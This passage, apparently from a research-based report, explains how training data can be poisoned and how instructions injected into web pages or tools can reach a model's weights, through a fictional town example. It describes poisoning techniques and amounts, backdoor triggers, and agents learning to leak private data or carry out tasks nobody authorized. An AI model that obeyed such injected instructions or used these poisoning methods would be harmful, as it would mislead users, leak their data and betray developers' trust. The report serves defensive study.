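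Most of these tests measure general knowledge and reasoning. TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, is the closest to the question here. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on more text also raised it, to 37.8%, and each result comes from a single training run. Gao and colleagues didn't plant false claims in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels would help a model resist the post about Frist.

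Labels of this kind are already in use. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes an open model, reports adding the content type, language, domain and source to the start of each pretraining text to make training more efficient. *MAPLE* (2026) reports adding a web address, country and continent to news articles, then testing the models with and without that information in the question. Testing both ways matters for Dunmarsh because a resident who asks who the mayor is won't usually name a newspaper.

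### Source preferences in the prompt

Models do respond to a source's apparent authority when its name is in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person or thing, such as someone's nationality. They measured how much the probability of one answer changed when they added sources:

$$SP = P(A\mid\text{tables with sources}) - P(A\mid\text{tables without sources})$$

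If the probability of answer A rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when its table is attributed to a government agency and the other table to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. The sources were invented too, so the models couldn't rely on what they knew about a particular newspaper. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

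Repetition could reverse these preferences. When Schuster and colleagues showed the same social media user's table twice, all the models favoured it over the government's. The average shift was 30 points, nearly as large as the 34 points when two different users each supplied a copy. But when they named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to how many people supported the claim.

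Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter for one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to keep its answers to prompts with repeated tables close to its original answers without repetition. Combined with an instruction about credibility, the adapter removed up to 79% of the repetition effect and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

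Other tests suggest that models are often influenced by sources they have good reason to ignore. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarize a reliable source and ignore an unreliable one. With Reuters as the reliable source, the unreliable one influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models moved toward a predictor's suggested answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%. According to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models are more sensitive to a source's popularity than to its reliability.

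None of this shows what happens when the same texts become training data. As with the brother's belief about London, the source is no longer present when a trained model answers, so it can matter only if it affected how the weights changed or was stored in them with the claim. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* could also compare two conflicting reports side by side, while a model trained on a news stream may receive them months apart.

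The results on repetition don't transfer directly to training either. Repeating a claim in training also strengthens it, but through additional gradient steps, and teaching a model to ignore a duplicate in its prompt doesn't reduce the effect of those steps. Schuster and colleagues' adapter changes how the model reads conflicting tables, which is a different skill from learning less from a copied article.

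### When a reliable newspaper is wrong

Suppose Dunmarsh's regional newspaper gets 95% of its election reports right, but its reporter misreads the count this time and wrongly names Frist as mayor. A reader with no other information still has good reason to believe the report. If the reader had thought Frist and Okoro equally likely to win, and a wrong report would always name the other candidate, the reader should now put the odds that Frist is mayor at 95 to 5, or 19 to 1.

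Then the council publishes minutes signed by Okoro as mayor. If such minutes are also right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent of the newspaper's, the odds become even. A local radio station that is right 80% of the time then reports that Okoro won, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in his favour. The newspaper's good record made its mistake more convincing, but the two independent sources together outweighed it.

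A trained model might not weigh the evidence in this way. In another version of their experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag false. The model learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training data included answers that contradicted the false definitions. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the model ignored the tags and favoured definitions that agreed with the answers.

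The test required the person's name, which appeared only in the definitions, so it may exaggerate how much the tag outweighs other evidence. But a model that had learned to rely on the newspaper could keep naming Frist after reading the minutes. The newspaper would presumably print a correction under the same trusted name, but a correction may not undo every effect of the original claim, as Tian and Rizoiu's card game showed.

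Other websites might also copy the mistaken report before the correction appears. A careful reader would count ten copies as one report, but ordinary training would take a gradient step on each copy.

### When the source label is forged

The person who posts the lie about Frist could put the newspaper's name at the top. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' data, only the tag identifies the source, so a false definition with a copied tag would look exactly like a real one. A forger may not need a real publisher's name. Gao and colleagues raised their model's score on common-sense questions by about six percentage points by starting the prompt with the address of a nonexistent quiz website. That result concerns the prompt, but it shows that a label can work even when the source it names doesn't exist.

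Leaving the labels out doesn't solve the problem, because a model can also infer the source from the writing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this as a sum over possible sources. If c is the text so far, w the next token and s a source, then

$$P(w\mid c) = \sum_s P(s\mid c)\,P(w\mid c,s)$$

P(s | c) is the probability that the text so far came from source s. Whoever writes the text can influence this probability, and therefore how much a reader trusts the text. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a post came from the newspaper, which is right 95% of the time, and a 90% chance that it came from an anonymous user, who is right half the time. The reader should give the post a 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54.5% chance of being right. If a liar imitates the newspaper's headline and style well enough to raise the 10% to 90%, that figure rises to 90.5%, although the claim is no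 more accurate.

*Steerable by Design* proposes giving the model such information through a separate channel, which the model can read but the text can't alter. The channel carries features of the upcoming text rather than verified publishers, and is meant to control what a model writes. A developer could adapt the idea by having the crawler record where it found each document, then feeding that record to the model through the channel. A post that claimed to come from the newspaper would then still be labeled with the site where it appeared.

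A secure label doesn't by itself affect what the model learns, so the developer would still need to test whether the model learns less from documents labeled untrusted. The label also wouldn't help if an attacker broke into the newspaper's website, or ran a site that published accurate news for months before planting a lie.

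## Deliberate poisoning of training text

Someone who wants a model to call Helen Frist the mayor of Dunmarsh can falsely attribute the claim to a newspaper, or try to publish so much text repeating it that the source hardly matters. Whether the second method works depends on how much of the text reaches the training data and on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### What an attacker can place

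Researchers describe a poisoner by what text the poisoner can place, how much of it, and what the poisoner knows about the training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or a billion tokens in every trillion. This attacker can write anything, but doesn't know the model's design or how the developer will later turn it into a chatbot. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) assumes a fixed number of documents instead, because 0.1% of a large model's data is an unrealistic amount of text for an attacker to place.

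Both teams put the planted text straight into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text would get that far. Their attacker is an ordinary web user who posts comments on other people's pages and can't choose which pages a developer collects. For a randomly chosen page, the chance that a planted comment ends up in the training data is

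$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page kept}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

where each probability assumes that the comment passed the stage before. The researchers looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in their own copies with planted text, and 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of those pages.

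At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The attacker could need more pages than that, because the researchers never posted on live websites, and many sites block automated comments. Their estimate also relies on the filters of a single open dataset, Dolma 3. They point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of that dataset's documents (0.067%), but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach it.

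Text planted in automated advertisements didn't reach the training data, because Common Crawl saves pages before the advertisements load. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims, because a false claim in ordinary prose resembles the content the rewriting model is meant to keep.

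Graf and colleagues also suspect that some developers are easier targets than others. Those who publish their data sources and filters give an attacker more to study, and in a language with little text online, the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the text. The researchers haven't tested how much either factor helps an attacker.

### Hidden triggers and false beliefs

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it. A false belief needs no trigger, so anyone who asks who runs Dunmarsh could get Frist's name. The lie therefore reaches more people, but a resident who knows better can notice it.

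Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on models with 600 million to seven billion weights. Three of their attacks were backdoors, which made a model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which might contain private information) or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and used conversations that favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. The researchers then tested the models on questions they hadn't seen in training, and one with seven billion weights wrongly answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

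### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning up to that time. They trained models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

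Each planted document began with a passage of real text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the surprise. A perplexity of 50 means the average token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options.

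A rise in perplexity of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 planted documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a reliable backdoor in any model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. According to Anthropic's summary, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others, so the larger models were, if anything, easier to poison.

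Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights, using a trigger that made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples needed.

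Packing many planted examples into the same training batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on the planted text, regardless of how much of it each step includes.

### Why a belief is different

These results don't show that 250 documents can make a model believe a lie. Ordinary text doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so nothing else in the training data counteracts the backdoor, whereas any honest text about a town would counteract a lie about it.

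Ideal training, as described earlier, reproduces the proportions in the text. If n planted documents and m honest ones complete the same sentence, the planted answer's share is

$$q = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

For a unique trigger, m is zero and q is 1, no matter how much unrelated text the developer adds. If 250 documents name Frist as mayor and ten name Okoro, q is 96%. If 250 documents misname a national capital and 100,000 honest ones name it correctly, q is about 0.25%. So 250 documents could be plenty for a lie about an obscure subject but far too few for one about a famous subject. This argument is based on the training loss, because Souly and colleagues didn't test any false beliefs.

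Gibberish is also easy to learn because the model doesn't have to connect it to anything else, whereas a believed claim has to hold up in related reasoning. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to make a model believe a false claim. Anthropic itself warns that the 250-document result may not extend to larger models or to more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

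Graf and colleagues provide some evidence on beliefs. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed copies into the pretraining data of five small models. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted brand. The models trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the approximate amount of planted text can be calculated from its reported share of all tokens.

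| Model size | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Rise in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million weights | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million weights | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million weights | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of planted text had similar effects, although the planted text made up a ten times smaller share of the larger model's training data. The absolute amount of planted text, rather than its share, may therefore matter for some beliefs as well as for backdoors. But the larger model might learn more from each example, which would hide any effect of dilution. The unpoisoned models also had almost no preference between the brands, so ordinary text can't have counteracted the planted text much. Planting a claim that contradicts thousands of ordinary documents would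 be a harder test, and nobody seems to have tried it across a similar range of model sizes.

The comparison also shows that a document count means little without the documents' length. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The smallest amount in the brand experiment, about 26,000 tokens, moved the preference by three points.

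### Medical misinformation

Some false beliefs are dangerous even if they change only a few answers. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., Nature Medicine, 2025) tested how little medical misinformation it takes to make a model's answers more harmful. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, replacing 0.001% of the training data with misinformation, or adding that much, increased harmful completions by 4.8%. Tian and Rizoiu note that the clinicians who judged the harm didn't know which model had written each passage. The poisoned model did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a developer relying on them would not have noticed the poisoning.

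A successful backdoor changes nearly every answer after the trigger, while the medical misinformation only modestly changed how often the model wrote something harmful. The same percentage of poisoned text also means more text in a larger training set. In a set of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is ten million tokens.

Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The check screens only what the model writes, so the misinformation stays in the weights. It also depends on the truth already being recorded. It could flag a correct answer about a new treatment that isn't yet in the graph, and no such database would contain the result of yesterday's election in Dunmarsh.

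### What survives later training

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by training it further, first on example conversations and often then on pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 0.1% of the data poisoned, this further training erased only one of their four attacks, the backdoor for harmful requests. The gibberish, the repeated prompts and the false beliefs all still had measurable effects. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

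Graf and colleagues' results on beliefs are less alarming, because later training on example conversations undid much of the shift. When planted text written as conversations made up 0.1% of the tokens, this training cut the shift from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, the largest model ended up with no shift. But their largest model had only 1.3 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues saw beliefs persist in models of up to seven billion. The two teams also used different planted texts and different later training, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

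Souly and colleagues continued ordinary pretraining on the model that switched to German, with no further planted text, for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier batches. They tried only three mixtures, so they couldn't tell what made one backdoor last longer than another. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive chatbot training.

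A false belief may not fade at all during later training unless the new text corrects it. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities, then trained them on 2,048 further batches that didn't mention those countries. The number of answers that began with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct capitals did suppress the false answers.

### When the answer and the decision come apart

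Most poisoning studies test for a false belief by asking the model about it. Tian and Rizoiu, in a study published this month, built the card game mentioned earlier to test whether a model's answer to a direct question predicts a decision that depends on the same fact. They trained pairs of models on texts that differed only in whether the added statements named a country's true capital or a false one. Each model then gave the clues in the game, which it had not seen in training.

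The board has eight cards, each naming a city. One is the true capital, one is the false capital from the training text, and six are other capitals. The program that runs the game gives each card a code of seven ones and zeros, chosen so that any two codes differ in exactly four places. It then asks the model one yes-or-no question for each place in the code, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The four cities are those whose codes have a one in that place. The model's answers form another seven-digit code, and the program picks the card whose code matches it most closely.

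A single wrong answer does no harm, because the result is still one step from the right card and at least three from every other. The true and false capitals are on opposite sides of only four questions. For the false card to win, the model has to side with it on at least three of those, or on two and then win a tie. If it does so on each question with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least three is

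$$4s^3(1-s) + s^4$$

In the smallest model, s was 0.424 after false training and between 0.269 and 0.286 after true training. With these values, the formula gives 21% and 6–7%, close to the measured 21.3% and 6.9%, although it ignores ties and the other six cards. The model always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but its answers matched that capital on fewer than half of the game's questions that distinguished the two capitals.

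| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False card picked, after true / false training | Correct card picked, after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

Direct questions therefore overstate how often a planted fact will guide a decision, but they also miss some of the damage. Gemma picked the correct card 26.4 points less often after false training, and only 10.3 points of that drop went to the false capital. When a model's answers mix the true capital with the false one, the closest code can belong to a third city, so the error no longer matches the lie that caused it.

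False training affected the game even for facts that passed the direct test. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training switched the model from the correct choice to the false one. The false capital had become almost as probable as the true one in these cases, which a test that records only the more probable answer can't detect.

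Correction worked less well than the model's answers to direct questions suggested, though the full results are more mixed than the failure described earlier. When false statements had replaced the true ones in training, later correction restored the right answer to at least 96.4% of direct questions. But the model picked the correct card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 88.4% for a model given the same correction without the earlier falsehoods. It chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, because its answers to the game's questions had become nearly random. When the false statements had only been added beside the true ones, accuracy on the boards after correction was 82.7%. A news stream is more like this second case, since a planted lie doesn't usually remove the honest reports.

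The false statements made up 21% or 35% of the tokens in the runs for which Tian and Rizoiu report a share, far more than an attacker could expect to place in a real training set. Their test with Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires is more realistic. The posts put the number of arson arrests at more than 180, but the police had taken legal action of various kinds against 183 people and charged 24 over fires that they had allegedly lit on purpose.

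Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on these posts, which made up 1.76% of its training tokens. The model then claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on unrelated text. Thirteen of the 15 answers were to questions that didn't mention arson. Only seven of the 15 repeated the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of the false claims.

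As training continued, the models repeated the false number less often, but it still affected their decisions. Partway through training, they gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies about how many people police had charged. By the end, they gave it in only three, but they often replaced it with another inflated number, such as 133. When the researchers applied simple rules that depended on whether the count exceeded 50 or 100, wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The posts don't account for all of these errors, because models trained on unrelated text made 68. Models trained on the corrected posts made 48. The study covers one family of claims and three training runs per condition, so the exact rates may not apply to other stories.

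### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Some researchers who track disinformation argue that propagandists are already poisoning chatbots by publishing huge amounts of text. Their usual example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that republish large numbers of articles but apparently have few human readers. Chatbots have repeated some of the network's claims, and these researchers believe its operators are publishing for the crawlers that collect training data.

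Other researchers reply that gaps in search results explain these cases. If no reputable outlet has written about an obscure rumour, a chatbot's web search may return only the sites that spread it, and the chatbot can repeat the rumour without any change to its weights. Tian and Rizoiu describe a similar case from before chatbots became popular. In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers taken from misleading web pages.

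If the claim is in the weights, a chatbot should repeat it with web search switched off, even after the websites disappear. If a search gap is the cause, the false answers should cite the propaganda sites, occur mostly on subjects with little other coverage, and stop once a reliable outlet covers the story. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has clearly retrieved it, which favours the search explanation for that answer, but the same articles may also have affected the weights.

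Graf and colleagues compare mass commenting with political propaganda and show that mass commenting could put text into training data. They don't report that any propaganda network has done this. Attackers can also manipulate search deliberately. The survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, describes many experiments in which attackers write documents to match particular queries. Filling a search gap on purpose would affect a chatbot's answers within days, rather than after the next training run.

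The two explanations would merge for a model that learns from the pages it reads. A propaganda article from one user's search could enter the weights and affect answers to everyone else, long after honest reporting had filled the gap.

### One large training run or many small ones

A model that updates every day might be easier to poison than a model trained once and then frozen. No study appears to have compared the two directly, so this claim rests mostly on argument.

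| Feature of frequent updates | Why it could help an attacker | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches of text | Planted documents make up a larger share | For backdoors, the number of documents matters more than the share |
| Less time for review | More planted text gets through | Nothing that compares the two schedules |
| Faster feedback | The attacker can see what worked and try again | Nothing that compares the two schedules |
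| Little or no chatbot training after each update | Nothing weakens the planted belief | Such training weakened planted brand preferences in small models |

Souly and colleagues' 420,000 planted tokens were 0.00016% of their largest model's training data, but they would be 0.42% of a daily update of 100 million tokens. The larger share might matter little for a backdoor, but it could matter a lot for a contested claim, because an update may contain only a few honest reports about Dunmarsh, and the older reports that could counter the lie are no longer in the training data. A developer can restore some of that evidence by replaying older text, although old articles about Joan Pell wouldn't help the model choose between Okoro and Frist.

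The closest experiments to this situation are on continued pretraining. *Layer of Truth* (2025) studies how a model's stored facts change when continued pretraining repeatedly exposes it to misinformation. Tian and Rizoiu cite it as evidence that false documents can change a model's factual preferences at this stage. This shows that updates are vulnerable, but not that they are more vulnerable than the original training.

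Daily updates could make training text harder or easier to review. They leave little time to check anything before the next update, but nobody reads a whole pretraining set either. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes expert screening on that scale as impractical and prohibitively expensive, whereas a team might manage to check the few claims in a daily batch that contradict what the model has already learned. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier research by Carlini and others estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that developers download, by making edits shortly before each copy. A system trained continuously on Wikipedia would have more chances to train on a page while it was false, but it would also train on the page again after an editor had repaired it.

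The most important difference may be that daily updates give the attacker faster feedback. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the planted text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. When a developer trains a model once a year, an attacker who guesses wrong has to wait a year to try again. With daily updates, the attacker can ask the model about Dunmarsh each morning, see whether the answer has moved toward Frist, and adjust the next day's posts. (If the model also learns from users' ratings, the attacker can influence it by rating its answers in those conversations.) The developer can also correct a false belief or return to the previous day's weights on any day, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

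## How injected instructions can reach the weights

The Dunmarsh events page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to recommend a brand of kettle. Normally the instruction affects an assistant only while the page is in its prompt, and the session doesn't change the weights. But if the operator trains the model on its own sessions, the instruction can have a lasting effect, though five things have to happen first.

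| Step | With the kettle page | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | An assistant opens the page to find the time of the reception | Removing text that human visitors can't see |
| Obeying or repeating | Its answer recommends the kettle or passes on the instruction | Teaching the model to treat web text as information |
| Storing | The operator keeps the conversation | Deleting sessions that include untrusted pages |
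| Selecting | A rating or a program marks the answer as a good example | Checking that the user asked for everything the assistant did |
| Training | An update makes similar answers more likely | Leaving the answer out of the loss, or testing the new weights before release |

Companies have known for a decade that users can misuse a system that learns from them. Metales and Grabenheinrich cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a warning. Within a day of its launch in 2016, users got Tay to post racist messages on Twitter, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the messages only repeated what users had told it to say, so it isn't clear how much Tay had learned.

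### What an update learns from the page

A model that trains on a session with the kettle page could learn that the page contained an instruction, which is true and might help it recognise similar pages. It could also learn a false claim from the page, such as that the council has endorsed the kettle. Or it could acquire a tendency to recommend that kettle or to obey instructions in web pages generally.

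The outcome depends largely on which tokens count in the loss. When developers fine-tune a model on conversations, they usually compute the loss only on the model's own turns, as *Kerkoporta* (2026) explains. If A is the set of positions that the model wrote, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

User messages and web pages still appear in x_{<t}, so they influence the predictions, but training doesn't teach the model to write them. The table shows what this implies for the kettle page.

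| How the page enters training | What lowers the loss | Likely lesson |
|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary document | Predicting the page's words | What such pages contain, including any false claims |
| As context for an answer that recommends the kettle | Giving that answer after reading the page | Obey instructions in pages |
| As context for an answer that gives only the time | Giving only the time after reading the page | Ignore instructions in pages |
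| Not at all, though the kettle answer remains | Recommending the kettle without having read the page | Recommend the kettle |

Leaving the page's tokens out of the loss therefore keeps the model from memorizing the page, but the model can still learn to obey injected instructions. Whether training on the page makes it more or less obedient depends on the answer that follows.

### A web page that trains the next agent

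*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) followed an injected instruction through all five steps in test environments. The paper studied a common way of training agents (models that act through websites and software tools). A strong "teacher" agent performs tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a cheaper "student" on records of what the teacher did.

In the web experiment, the researchers hid an instruction in some of the pages, asking the agent to send private information to an outside server. Two other models then labelled each record with a goal and discarded records that made little sense. The training data still included 1,242 records, 2.3% of the total, in which the teacher had obeyed the instruction. In another experiment, the instruction was in the output of a shop's customer-service tool, and the teacher obeyed it in 200 of the 4,000 records.

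After training, the students obeyed the same instruction in 92% of web tasks, up from 41%, and in 100% of shop tasks, up from 17%. Their success at the ordinary tasks also rose, from 0.6% to 16% on the web and from 23% to 44% in the shop, so a developer who checked only task success would see only an improvement.

Boisvert and colleagues tried to catch the bad records with four existing safety models. The best one found 69% of the bad web records without flagging any harmless ones, but it found less than 10% of the bad shop records. The only model that did better on the shop records found 21% of the bad ones and also flagged half the harmless ones.

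The best web filter would still have left more than 370 bad records. When the researchers planted bad examples directly, it took at least 225 to have any effect, and about 450 made the agent misbehave 99% of the time. Filtering might have weakened the attack considerably, but the researchers didn't test this by retraining a student on the filtered data.

Later training that rewarded only task completion didn't remove the behaviour either. A model that had learned from planted records improved from 35% to 45% on ordinary shop tasks over three rounds of reinforcement learning, but still misbehaved in 99.6% of tests. The tasks in those rounds didn't contain the trigger, and an agent can complete a task while leaking information, so the reward didn't discourage leaking.

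The students were tested with the same instruction that their teachers had been given in training, so the experiment shows only that they learned to follow that instruction, not that they became more likely to follow instructions in general. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes effective defences for this kind of data collection as an open problem.

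### Obedience learned from honest users

A model can become more likely to follow injected instructions even if no attacker influences its training. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied personal agents that learn from their users' reactions. In the learning phase, a simulated user asked the agent to read a file or message and carry out the task described in it, then thanked the agent for doing so. In the test, the user asked only for a report or summary of the text, and a stranger had added a similar task to it.

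The researchers trained LoRA adapters for three models with 64 reinforcement-learning updates per task. Averaged over five tasks, the share of tests in which the agent carried out the stranger's request rose from 7.2% to 46.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 1.2% to 18.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 3.0% to 6.0% for Inkling-Small. The share rose in only 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. In one of those 8, Qwen went from never sending an unauthorized message to sending one in 77.5% of tests.

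Wang and colleagues call the mistake authorization conflation. The users' thanks showed that carrying out the task was right, but no example showed that it was right only because the user had asked. The learned behavior also extended to new wordings. On a task where the original Qwen model never followed injected instructions, a trained copy followed commands, to-do items and conditional requests in at least 80% of tests, and instructions in code comments in 37.5%. This is closer to a general disposition than anything in Boisvert and colleagues' results.

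The way the system calculated rewards suggests how a real injection could get through selection. A model scored each of the agent's actions using the user's reply or the tool output that followed. If an agent obeyed an injected instruction and the tool reported success, the scoring model might reward the action even though the user never wanted it. Wang and colleagues kept attackers out of the learning phase, so they didn't test this.

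Better examples can help. In one version of the experiment, the agent learned by writing itself text instructions instead of changing its weights. Its unauthorized actions fell from 35% to 5.8% when half of the conversations praised it for reporting on a file without doing the task written in it. Praising it for reading files that contained no task made no difference. Nobody has shown that the same remedy works for weight updates.

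### When a description becomes behaviour

An instruction can also enter training as ordinary text, with no example of a model obeying it. *Taken out of context*, the 2023 paper with the two disagreeing news sources, also tested whether a model can learn a behaviour from a description of it. In the first experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. One description said a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training data contained no example of Pangolin doing so. The test prompt named Pangolin and asked a question in English.

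After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved as described in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% for the original model. Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. Training on 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised the figure to 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots doing other tasks helped only when the training data also included the paraphrases.

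The task was harder when the prompt identified the chatbot only by a detail such as its maker's name, because the model had to combine information from two documents. The best model succeeded in 9% of these tests. Even small models could learn to recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them. The models dated from 2020 and 2023, so current models may well do better.

If these results carry over to commands, one page saying that AI assistants should recommend a particular kettle is unlikely to change a model's behaviour, even if other sites copy it word for word, but hundreds of differently worded texts might. The model would also have to recognise that it is one of those assistants, whereas Berglund and colleagues told it in their prompts which chatbot to imitate.

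Later rewards can turn a weak tendency into a habit. In another experiment, the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on the descriptions and then used reinforcement learning, with a prompt asking Pangolin for a film review. The model received up to one point for a positive review and ten points for any answer in German. After 500 steps, it answered in German 88% of the time. A copy that had never read about Pangolin didn't discover the larger reward. The trained model tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the behaviour no longer depended on the description.

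### What one user's ratings can teach

The attacker can also be an ordinary user. Many providers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and use them in preference training, which makes highly rated answers more likely. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could plant false facts this way. The user chooses the prompts and the ratings but can't write the model's answers.

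Their attack asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The user then gives a thumbs-up when the model chooses the false one, and a thumbs-down when it chooses the true one. In most of the experiments, training used a method called KTO, which lowers

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,(r-z_0)\big)\big],\qquad r=\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_0(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The difference r measures how much more probable the answer is under the current model than under the original one, and z₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall. σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. Like the next-token loss, this formula has no term for whether the answer is true.

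The random choice gets the model to produce a false statement it would normally avoid, which the user can then reward. It also leaves the model something to learn, because an answer that the prompt already makes certain produces almost no gradient. The instruction to pretend had this problem, as it made false answers so likely that training on them changed little. GPT-5 chose the false statement in 43% of trials, and the smaller open model Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%.

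Most experiments trained Zephyr-7B, another open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The test questions didn't mention any random choice. The table gives the results for invented animals, false financial news, and program code that skips a standard security check.

| What the attacker planted | Model chooses it from two options | Model produces it in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
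| Invented animals | 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts also contained the target question | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

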